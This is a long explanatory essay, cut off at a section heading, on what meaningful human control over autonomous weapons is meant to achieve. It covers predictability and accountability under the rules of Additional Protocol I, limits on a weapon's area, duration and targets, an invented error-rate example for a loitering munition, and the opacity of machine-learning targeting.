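# Predictability and accountability as the two aims of human control over autonomous weapons

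## What is human control over an autonomous weapon meant to achieve?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. People design it, buy it and decide to switch it on, but nobody chooses the particular tank, radar or person that it strikes. Since 2013, governments, lawyers, armed forces and campaign groups have debated how much control people must keep over such weapons. The usual term is "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep more than nominal control over a weapon's use. Recent United Nations drafts instead use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

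Participants in the debate rarely reject human control outright, but they disagree about what it consists of and often don't say what it is for. According to one argument, it has two aims. Control should provide predictability, so that the weapon's user can say beforehand what effects it will have where and when it is used. It should also secure accountability, so that some person is answerable for those effects and could face blame, punishment or another sanction.

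### From sensor data to the use of force

Sensor-fuzed submunitions, a kind of artillery ammunition already in service, are a simple example of the mechanism. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes how they work. A gun fires a projectile to an area that its crew has fixed in advance, where the projectile releases two submunitions. Their sensors take readings of the objects below, and their electronics compare these readings with a target profile, a stored description of the intended kind of target in terms that the sensors can measure. A submunition detonates if an object matches the profile and destroys itself if nothing does. People program the profile, determine the target's position, calculate the trajectory and check the weather before launch, after which nobody can intervene.

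Other systems follow the same sequence over a larger area and a longer time. The Israeli Harpy NG is a loitering munition, an aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack one without human approval.

The user of such a weapon chooses a target description, a place and a period. What the weapon strikes, and exactly when and where, depends on what fits the description in that place during that period. A soldier who locks a guided missile onto a tank has chosen that tank, whereas the user of a Harpy has chosen something like "enemy radars in this area until this afternoon" and may not know how many there are. A mobile radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be next to a hospital when the munition finds it. According to Musco Eklund, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the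 humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, is sceptical of autonomy in selecting and attacking targets because the user would not know the exact timing, location or nature of the attack.

The definition of an AWS given above follows the one the United States Department of Defense adopted in 2012. It is broad enough to include missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, loitering munitions, and arguably landmines. Sweden has objected that definitions of this kind include weapons that armed forces have used for decades without humanitarian complaint. The British Ministry of Defence instead reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon can do. The broad definition suits the question of control better, because users of existing weapons already face uncertainty about what those weapons will strike. However,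 it does not separate harmless cases, such as a missile shield over a military base, from troubling ones, such as a munition that searches for targets over inhabited areas.

Writers on autonomy often sort systems by a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, selecting and attacking. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its function for a while, then waits for a person's input, such as approval of a target. With a human on the loop, the machine performs the whole function while a person monitors it and can step in if it fails. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the machine runs, as with sensor-fuzed submunitions. Under the American definition, a supervised weapon is an AWS because it will attack unless somebody stops it, but a weapon that waits for approval of every target is not. Remotely piloted drones also fall outside the definition because,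 as *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) points out, a person controls any use of their weapons at all times.

The deployer is the person, usually a commander, who decides to use the weapon in a given attack. The operator is the person who supervises the weapon or approves its attacks while it runs. A weapon with nobody in or on the loop has a deployer but no operator.

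Both aims fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care and every feasible step to spare civilians.

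These rules require a commander to weigh expected harm against anticipated advantage before attacking, which is impossible without some idea of what the weapon will hit. The ICRC concludes that people must make these judgements with knowledge of the surroundings and reasonably close in time to the attack, and that the assumptions behind them must still hold when the attack takes place. The United States holds that a person can complete the judgements before activating the weapon, provided the weapon is reliable enough. Both positions depend on predicting what the weapon will do, but they differ over how long a prediction remains valid.

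### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a small British non-governmental organisation that works on harm from weapons. Article 36 wrote it in response to British policy on unmanned and automated systems. The organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In the paper, it made that ban part of a wider claim that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

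The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" excludes control that is only formal. In November 2013 states met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular kinds of weapon. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) described to them a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is formally in the loop but has no substantive control. Article 36 therefore asked what kind of control people should exercise over an autonomous weapon, and at what point that control stops being meaningful.

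The purpose of "meaningful human control" was deliberately left open. Article 36 (2016) described the term as an approach for structuring a debate, not as its conclusion. This openness helped the phrase spread, since supporters and opponents of a ban could both use it, but it also let the meaning drift. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Control could then mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or single attacks, and the paper urged speakers to be explicit about which they meant.

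Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, gave the idea a fuller statement. Heather Roff was then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They derive the requirement from two premises:

- People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
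- A person who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

Together, the premises rule out both the absence of a human and a human who is in control only in name. They don't specify how much awareness the person needs, or how far away the person may be in time or distance.

Roff and Moyes name four things that give people control over any technology: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a briefing published the same month, contains the same list. It also suggests simplifying the problem of definition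 by understanding "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as those that operate without the necessary human control.

Roff and Moyes argue that a commander is less able to foresee outcomes when a weapon is less predictable, its environment is more complex, and it operates over a wider area and for longer. For this reason they insist that humans exercise control over each individual attack. If lawyers and armed forces came to treat strikes on scattered targets across a whole campaign as one "attack", each legal judgement would rest on very little information. They conclude that an autonomous weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that the law does not settle in practice where one attack ends and another begins, so it is unclear how their rule would apply to weapons that operate for long periods.

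### Elements and goals

By 2020 the debate had produced a great many lists of this sort. Musco Eklund compared the definitions of nine states, groups of states and organisations, in material published up to November 2019, and found six recurring elements:

- control of the context in which the weapon operates;
- understanding of the weapon;
- understanding of the environment;
- predictability and reliability;
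- human supervision and the ability to intervene;
- accountability.

She treated ethical considerations, including human dignity, as an additional element.

Musco Eklund wrote that predictability, one of the six elements, could express "a more overarching 'goal-element'" that the others are meant to achieve. Limits on the context make the weapon's effects more predictable, and so does a better understanding of the weapon or the environment. People want these limits and this understanding largely because they want to know what will happen. She did not develop the idea further, and she mentioned accountability mainly to explain why some of the nine had asked for it.

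She concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to be the basis of any regulation, and that some versions of its elements clash with accepted practice. For example, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents many developing countries, wanted direct human control and supervision "at all times". Sensor-fuzed submunitions do not meet that standard, nor do many other weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

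In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) collected official statements, policy papers and academic works from 2013 to 2021 that described a condition as necessary for meaningful human control or as contributing to it. He gave every statement equal weight, regardless of who made it. He sorted the conditions into Musco Eklund's six categories, then merged and split these until he had five. *Awareness* is the deployer's knowledge of the weapon, the environment and how the two will interact. *Weaponeering* is the choice of means for the attack, including the choice not to use an autonomous weapon at all. *Context control* covers limits on the weapon's task and surroundings and, more controversially, a live link to an operator. The other two are *predictability* and *accountability*.

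Kwik also searched the same material for causal phrases such as "is a function of" or "would require", which let him put the elements in order. Awareness comes first and informs the choice of weapon and the limits placed on it. Awareness and limits together make prediction possible. Accountability comes last and results from all the earlier elements, so Kwik treated it as a goal too, rather than as a step a deployer can carry out when planning an attack.

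Kwik built on what his sources shared and put aside much of what divided them, so some of the agreement he found comes from his method. The lawyer Thilo Marauhn, for example, had reduced meaningful human control to cognition, which is the decision-maker's knowledge of consequences, and volition, which is an intent that stays with people through supervision, programming or deployment. Marauhn's account leaves out accountability, and Kwik set that omission aside because he was looking for common ground. Kwik's framework is good evidence of how participants in the debate connect their demands, but it does not establish whether those connections hold in law. He named a test against a body of law such as IHL as the next step.

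### The argument in steps

Once prediction and accountability stand apart from the means of reaching them, the case for human control takes the following form.

1. The rules on attacks bind people, and people can apply them only if they can foresee, at least roughly, what an attack will do.
2. Limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration, number of attacks and surroundings narrow the range of effects that it can have.
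3. So a user who understands the weapon and the place, and who sets suitable limits, can predict the effects.
4. It is fair to hold a person to account for an outcome if the person understood what they were doing and the outcome depended on what they did or failed to do.
5. A deployer who understands the weapon and the situation, and whose decision causes the weapon's use, meets both conditions.
6. Foresight of the effects is part of this understanding, so the limits that make a weapon predictable also help to make its deployer accountable.
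7. Human control that combines limits, understanding and a person's decision to use the weapon therefore serves both aims.

These steps do not require a person to approve each target. Critics of AWS find this hardest to accept, but it is also a large part of the argument's appeal, because it allows for control over a weapon that nobody can recall, provided the deployer has restricted its operation tightly enough beforehand.

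The argument makes two claims, and one could be wrong even if the other is right. The first, that limits narrow a weapon's effects, is about engineering and battlefields, so tests can refute it. The second, that understanding and causation are enough for accountability, is a question of ethics and criminal law that no weapon test can settle.

Predictability supports accountability more than the reverse. A deployer who can foresee the effects of an attack knows enough to answer for them, while appointing someone to take the blame does not itself make a weapon easier to predict. However, Roff and Moyes write that people who expect to face consequences have a reason to meet the standards set for them. Such people presumably also have a reason to find out what a weapon will do before they use it.

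A commander may also be able to predict what a weapon will do but not take the trouble to do so. Even with good data, sensible limits and full training, they may sign the order without reading it. Human control therefore depends heavily on the person's cognitive involvement, meaning how well they understand the weapon and the situation and how much thought they give to the decision to attack.

### Longer lists of aims

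People have wanted more from human control than prediction and accountability. One longer list, drawn up for automated decisions of every kind, has five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. Where the human belongs depends on the purpose. For safety, a person belongs wherever measurement shows that a person reduces errors, which may be far from the moment of attack. For responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment might do, provided that everyone knows who holds it. Consent requires involving the people the decision affects. For institutional stability, the appearance of control may be enough.

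Consent has no obvious application to an enemy under attack, and Article 36 meant its example of the fire button to expose control that is only apparent. The other three purposes bear directly on weapons. None of them is called predictability. The closest is safety, but a weapon with rare, random errors might harm fewer civilians on average than soldiers do and still leave its user unable to predict what it will hit.

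One framework specific to weapons gives the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive civilian harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon's conduct breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

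The framework then grades control on five levels:

| Level | Who selects the target and starts the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort |
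| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set at planning or activation |

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on rules for exceptions, based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only defends against incoming objects. Level 3 might be acceptable where planners have already picked the targets, or in open sea or desert with no civilians nearby. A weapon with features that make its behaviour harder to foresee, such as loitering or learned decision-making, would need control closer to levels 1 and 2.

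This default rule conflicts with the two-part argument at level 5. Conditions can change between launch and attack, as with the radar that moves next to a hospital, so limits set in advance are not enough under the rule unless they confine the weapon so severely in space and time that its targeting decisions remain traceable to a person. The Dutch government held nearly the opposite view, that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage.

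The history of the British Brimstone missile gives the stricter side some support. An early version searched for targets by itself inside an area that its operator had designated. This mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, however, so the episode is evidence of military caution, not of illegality. Both sides accept that tight enough limits can substitute for a human decision about each target, but they disagree about how tight the limits must be and who should decide that.

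Human dignity is a third aim of human control, which the argument from predictability and accountability leaves out, and it allows no such compromise. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that even in war, a decision to kill must be compatible with acknowledging the other as a person. He argues that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die. Susanne Burri disagrees. She argues that a robot that attacks an enemy combatant as its algorithms direct shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none when it hunts its prey. Her critics reply that checking whether someone is a legitimate target is different from valuing that person's life, and that an algorithm can at best do the checking.

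Better limits and a better-informed deployer do not resolve Sparrow's objection. Even if a weapon's effects were wholly predictable and its commander fully answerable for every death, no human being would have considered the particular person it killed. On most accounts, dignity requires a human decision as the last step before each killing. That requirement does not affect a system that shoots down incoming shells, but it would rule out a weapon that seeks out infantry by itself, however small the area it operates in and however short the time it operates for.

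## What must an attacker foresee, and how do limits on the weapon make that possible?

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. It has no rules specific to autonomous weapons, but several of its general rules depend on what an attacker expects an attack to do.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. These states must still follow customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), pairs each of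 the Protocol's main rules on attacks with a customary one.

### Rules that depend on foresight

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. To know whether they can limit the effects, attackers need a fairly good idea of how the weapon will behave where they use it.

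Article 51 also contains the principle of proportionality, under which an attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are forecasts. Before bombing a fuel depot, a commander has to estimate how many people are nearby and how much losing the fuel would hamper the enemy. The outcome does not settle whether the decision was lawful. An attack that kills no civilians may still have been unlawful if the commander had every reason to expect many deaths.

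Article 57 breaks the principle of precautions down into specific duties for those who plan or decide upon an attack:

- to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- to choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- to refrain from launching an attack that they can expect to be disproportionate.

Someone must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

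According to the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, the duty to minimise harm applies even if the expected harm is not excessive. If two weapons would destroy the same radar and neither would cause excessive harm, the attacker must still use the less harmful one where feasible. The attacker must therefore compare the harm expected from an autonomous weapon with the harm expected from the alternatives, which may include a missile that a person aims.

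The meaning of "feasible" is often controversial. The considerations that the ICRC lists include the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy and blast radius of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians and the protection of the attacker's own forces. An autonomous weapon may help protect those forces, since it can search for air defences without putting a pilot at risk. One dispute is over how much extra risk to civilians this benefit can justify.

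Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Its reviewers must consider how the weapon is likely to perform in its intended conditions. According to Boulanin and colleagues, such a review also gives a first indication of the human control that lawful use requires. It might find that a munition is acceptable at sea but not in towns. The reviewers cannot know who will be standing next to a particular target years later, so the commander must judge that.

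### Who judges, and by what standard

Article 57 places its first duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, which for an AWS usually means the deployer and the deployer's staff. It does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. In an aircraft, that may be the pilot, who notices a school bus and turns away. If nobody can contact a munition after launch, nobody can act on what becomes apparent later, so a judgement made before launch has to cover the whole flight.

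The words "expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" refer to what people could know and do at the time. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik compares a deployer's precautions with those a reasonable officer would take in the same position. Boulanin and colleagues say that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it, but not complete certainty, because engineers cannot foresee a system's behaviour in every situation.

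None of this sets a numerical level of certainty for an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the fixed threshold of certainty often assumed in discussions of targeting law, partly because it does not match how armed forces choose targets. If they are right, no accuracy figure alone can make an autonomous weapon lawful, because the same figure might be good enough for an attack on a warship far out at sea and much too low for an attack on a target beside a market.

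How far ahead a commander must look depends on when the attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack with an AWS begins when someone activates the weapon. From then on, it endangers everything in its area that fits the target profile, even before its sensors detect anything. They draw on a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally thought that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers someone. A rival interpretation is that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

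If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, a nine-hour search by a Harpy is a single attack, and the commander's forecast must hold for nine hours. If the attack begins when the weapon selects a target, the relevant period lasts only moments, but no person is making a judgement during it. Treating activation as the start demands more of commanders and gives them a strong reason to keep missions short. It also fits the wording of Article 57 better, because people plan and decide before activation.

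### Does the law already require human control?

Lawyers agree that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must comply with these rules. They disagree about whether a person must make the judgements they require, or whether it is enough that the weapon's attacks are lawful.

Jensen (2020), a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law does not require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis before an attack, and weapons may one day do that analysis as well as people or better. He adds that the states in the CCW talks have never acknowledged a requirement for human involvement. He quotes another lawyer, Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred reading of the law as a product of its history that could change with the times.

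The ICRC takes the opposite view, that people must make these judgements themselves. AI systems used in attacks must enable them to do so, it adds in a statement that Jensen quotes. Boulanin and colleagues give a reason based on proportionality. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and no formula sets how much military advantage justifies a given loss of civilian life. A weapon works with sensor readings and stored profiles, which can inform a value judgement but, according to many experts, cannot replace it.

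The British position does not fully match either side. The United Kingdom told the CCW talks that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing law was inadequate, and that weapons unable to meet its standards would remain unlawful to use. Jensen cites this to show how widely states differ. But the United Kingdom also said that safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use together establish human control. Boulanin and colleagues accept the value of early safeguards, but hold that these cannot replace control at the point of use, because people can judge a particular attack only at that point.

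The wording of Article 57 favours the ICRC's view of who has to judge, because it places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. It is less clear about how specific their judgement must be. A commander might decide beforehand that every vessel matching a warship profile in a closed stretch of sea is a lawful target, which is a human judgement but not one about each ship. Jensen's evidence from the CCW talks shows that states have not settled the question, so it does not show that they accept his view.

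Both readings require prediction. The commander has to know how well the weapon carries out the analysis if Jensen is right, and also enough about the surroundings to make the judgement personally if the ICRC is right. At a workshop of about thirty specialists in Stockholm in June 2019, Boulanin and colleagues found that both camps expected users to apply the same kinds of control, at least for now. Those who trusted technology thought better machines might reduce the need for such control, while the others thought the law would always require it. The workshop is evidence of agreement among invited experts, not among states, and ICRC staff co-wrote the report.

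### Choosing the weapon and setting its limits

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control:

- *Control over the weapon's parameters* means restricting its targets, its area and time of operation, and its effects, and building in ways to shut it down.
- *Control over the environment* means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them away while it operates.
- *Control through human–machine interaction* means supervising the weapon and intervening when necessary.

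Kwik presents much the same measures in the order a deployer comes to them, starting with weaponeering, the choice of weapon. Deciding against an AWS removes the uncertainties of autonomy, though the alternative weapon has its own uncertainties. Full power to decide on a weapon's use doesn't help a commander predict its effects. Two writers quoted by Kwik suggest that this power can make up for not understanding the effects, but that is true only if the commander refuses to use a weapon they don't understand.

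If the deployer chooses an AWS, *system control* covers its settings. The deployer might restrict its tasks, targets or munitions, or program it to hold fire until an enemy fires at it. Some systems can keep learning during a mission, which may improve their performance but makes them less predictable, so the deployer may want to switch that function off. The deployer can set only the limits that the weapon's design allows, and must reject the weapon if the law demands a limit it doesn't offer.

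*Operational control* covers the scope of the mission and the conditions around it, such as a boundary, a time limit or a closed road. Kwik classes limits on area and time as operational control, whereas Boulanin and colleagues count the same limits among the weapon's parameters. Kwik calls the disputed live link to an operator *linked control*.

Each limit deals with a different source of uncertainty, and none of them deals with all of it:

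| Limit | Uncertainty that it reduces | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | What kinds of object can trigger an attack | Whether civilian objects resemble the profile |
| Area | Where an attack can happen and what the sensors will encounter | What enters the area after launch |
| Duration | How much conditions can change after planning | Sudden changes within the period |
| Number of attacks | How often an error can recur | Whether any single attack is an error |
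| Type of munition | How far harm spreads from the point of impact | Who is within that distance |
| Exclusion zones and barriers | Whether civilians are present | Whether people notice and obey them |
| Self-destruction or deactivation | What the weapon does once it passes its limits | Whether the mechanism works |
| Live supervision | How the attack responds to unforeseen changes | Whether the link holds and the person reacts in time |

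Limits on target type work best for things that are military by nature. Someone who activates a defence against incoming missiles can reasonably assume that whatever matches the target profile is a lawful target and will stay one. But a bridge or a house is a military objective only while its use, location or purpose makes it one. If enemy soldiers leave a house, it may no longer be a lawful target, even though its shape and temperature may hardly change. The problem is worse with people, because a fighter can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon and its surroundings could ever be enough for weapons that target people.

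Even a profile of a purely military object can match civilian objects, such as vehicles that resemble the intended military ones, according to Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the organisation's notes on a draft from the CCW talks. Article 36 says that limiting the types of target could reduce the number of unintended objects that fit the profile. However, a narrower profile may also exclude some real targets, such as a tank under a camouflage net.

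Area and duration affect each other. A munition that moves around encounters more objects than a stationary one, and a longer flight gives people and vehicles more time to arrive. No single limit in hours or square kilometres suits every mission, because an hour over open sea may bring fewer surprises than a minute over a town. Boulanin and colleagues describe a case in which the effects are foreseeable mainly because the place is limited. If there are no civilians in the area, the user can reasonably rely on the assumptions made during planning. When the targets are among civilians, those assumptions are not enough to make the effects foreseeable, and the user also needs strict limits on area and time, as well as supervision.

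Efforts to keep civilians out of the area where a weapon operates have had mixed results. Operators of air-defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away while a system is active. This is practical because crews carry radios and traffic is fairly easy to track. Armies relied on fences and warning signs around landmines, but these did not reduce the risk to civilians, and in 1997 states adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The comparison with loitering munitions is inexact, because mines remained dangerous for much longer than any loitering munition can stay in the air, but it shows that a control that looks sound in a plan can fail in practice.

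Live supervision helps users deal with events that nobody foresaw, which the other limits leave open. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users need it in all but the most static and predictable conditions. But an enemy can remove it by jamming the link, so a user who expects jamming has to rely more on narrowly defined targets and automatic shutdown. They also state that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, but sensor-fuzed submunitions do not, and neither do mines, which they class as a crude form of autonomous weapon. Whether the law requires live supervision depends partly on what a person can do with it, which the later discussion of understanding and attention takes up.

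Users can often compensate for a weakness in one kind of control by tightening another. Kwik describes a commander who has trouble understanding an advanced system and so restricts its use more severely. Participants at the Stockholm workshop worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, varying the target, the surroundings and the weapon's sensors. They found no combination of controls that suited every case. The exercises relied on expert judgement and did not measure how much any limit improves prediction.

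### The particular target, the average and the worst case

A "predictable" weapon may be one whose user can foresee which particular target it will strike, how often it will make mistakes, or how much harm it could do at worst. A weapon can be predictable in one of these ways but not the others.

The user of an AWS usually cannot predict which particular target it will strike, and Boulanin and colleagues regard this as the core problem. Tight limits can shrink the set of possible targets. If intelligence shows only one radar on an island, the user knows in practice what a radar-seeking munition will hit there, whereas the user of an AWS over a busy road knows only what kind of target it will hit.

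A weapon's average error rate describes its performance over many uses. Tests might show, for example, that it wrongly attacks one in every two hundred civilian vehicles its sensors examine. This estimate is useful only if the conditions of the mission resemble those of the tests. Even then, the user cannot predict from it which vehicles the weapon will wrongly attack, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

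The worst case depends mainly on the weapon's physical limits. A munition with one small warhead and fuel for ten minutes can do only limited damage, however badly its software performs. The user can therefore set an upper bound on the harm without knowing the error rate, but can't infer from that bound how likely the harm is.

The rules in the Protocol draw on all three. Verification concerns the particular target, or at least the class of objects it belongs to. Proportionality requires estimating the expected harm, for which an average is a natural starting point. The rule against weapons whose effects nobody can limit is closest to the worst case. The CCW draft of July 2024 would bar any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and control. Article 36 takes this as a reason for concrete limits on the duration, area and scale of attacks. Such limits help users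 anticipate effects by making errors less likely, and control effects by capping the damage.

### An invented example: vehicles on a road

This case and its figures are invented. A commander wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from using a road that also carries civilian traffic. Unlike the Harpy, her loitering munition carries several small missiles, so it can attack more than once. Its software compares each vehicle its sensors detect with a profile of the enemy's armoured vehicles.

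Let *N* be the number of civilian vehicles that the sensors examine during the mission. Let *p* be the probability that the munition wrongly attacks any one of them. The probability that it spares a given civilian vehicle is then 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle makes a mistake about another neither more nor less likely, the probability that it spares all of them is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one wrongful attack is therefore

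1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table gives the results for four missions, supposing that the munition has enough missiles and stays ready to attack throughout.

| Error rate per vehicle (*p*) | Civilian vehicles examined (*N*) | Chance of at least one wrongful attack | Average number of wrongful attacks | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 63% | 1 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5% | 0.05 | Below 0.01% |
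| 5% | 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 5% | 200 | Above 99.9% | 10 | Above 99% |

If the munition has a 0.5% chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle it examines, and 50 civilian vehicles an hour use the road, it will examine 200 of them in a four-hour mission, with a 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack. Shortening the mission to twelve minutes reduces the number of vehicles to 10 and the chance to 5%, without changing the weapon. The commander could achieve the same reduction by closing the road to most civilian traffic.

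Other limits reduce *p* instead of *N*. A profile that matches only tracked vehicles would exclude most civilian trucks. An operator who stopped half of all wrongful attacks would halve the effective error rate, reducing the chance of at least one wrongful attack on the four-hour mission from 63% to 39%. In this example, the shorter mission helps far more than the operator, unless the operator stops nearly every error.

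Now suppose that the commander's figure for *p* is wrong. She estimated 0.5% from the tests, but the true rate on this road is 5%. This can happen when conditions differ from those in the tests, a particular problem with machine learning. She has limited the mission to twelve minutes and 10 civilian vehicles, and she expects a 5% chance of a wrongful attack. The real chance is 40%, eight times what she predicted. To bring it down to 5%, she would have to limit the munition to a single civilian vehicle. Her limits still reduced the risk, since a wrongful attack would have been almost certain with 200 vehicles.

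If the commander caps the munition at two attacks, it can make at most two wrongful attacks, whether the error rate *p* is 0.5% or 50%. One of those attacks could still hit a full bus, so she would also need a small warhead to limit the harm from each attack.

If errors are independent, a cap of two attacks makes little difference on the short mission. Even at an error rate of 5%, the chance of three or more wrongful attacks is about 1%, and the 40% chance of at least one stays the same unless real targets use up the permitted attacks first. The cap matters much more if errors are not independent. Ten civilian trucks of the same model, in the same dust and evening light, may all produce similar sensor data. If the software misclassifies one, it will probably misclassify the others.

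In the extreme case, the software has a 5% chance of misclassifying all ten trucks and otherwise misclassifies none. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is then 5%, compared with 40% when errors are independent. But when an error occurs, a munition with enough missiles will attack all ten trucks. The average is half a wrongful attack per mission in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average cannot tell them apart. A cap of two attacks would prevent eight of the ten.

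The Protocol does not specify whether a 5% or a 40% chance is acceptable. That depends on how much the commander gains by stopping the armoured vehicles, how many people the civilian vehicles carry, and what alternatives she has. If twelve minutes are enough to stop the enemy column, she is not permitted to choose four hours, even if the expected civilian harm over four hours would not be excessive. If the attack begins at activation, she could arguably count the foreseeable errors as part of the expected civilian harm from one attack and weigh them against its military advantage. If a new attack begins each time the munition selects a target, each strike must be judged by whether somebody did everything feasible to verify that particular vehicle, which cannot be established from a low average error rate.

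## How far can weapons that use machine learning be predicted?

The commander in the invented road example relied on an error rate that was ten times too low. Machine learning makes that kind of mistake more likely, because even the system's designers can't fully describe how it will behave.

Engineers write the target profile of a sensor-fuzed submunition, so they can list the measurements that will set it off. With machine learning, they instead collect many labelled examples, such as images marked "tank" or "bus", and an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels. The model may then recognise a tank from angles and in weather that no engineer described. But nobody has written down the rule it follows, and a person will not find it by reading through the model's settings, which may number in the millions. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a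 "black box".

Opacity is more dangerous when nobody checks the model's output before an attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of an opaque system that identifies objects. If the system only reports what it detects, nothing happens until a person decides what to do. If it is part of an autonomous weapon, a misidentification can lead directly to an attack that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have.

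### Technical predictability, operational predictability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two senses of "predictable". Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as well as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a particular mission.

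A Harpy that recognises enemy radars as well in war as it did in tests has high technical predictability. Its operational predictability may still be low, because its user doesn't know which radars will be transmitting over the next nine hours. Better engineering can improve technical predictability, but operational predictability also depends on the place, the enemy and the length of the mission, so context control has more influence on it.

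Holland Michel also discusses understandability, which is how well a given person can grasp what a system does and why. It varies from person to person, so an engineer may understand a model that the officer using it does not. A system can be predictable without being understandable, for example if crews have used it for years in the same conditions. Understanding matters most when conditions change. Someone who knows that a model relies on heat can work out that it may struggle in a desert at midday, which they could not tell just from knowing that it was right 99 times out of 100.

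*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, describes predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable. A manufacturer therefore can't certify a weapon as predictable once and for all. The same munition may be predictable enough for one crew over open water but not for another over a town.

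### Sources of unpredictability

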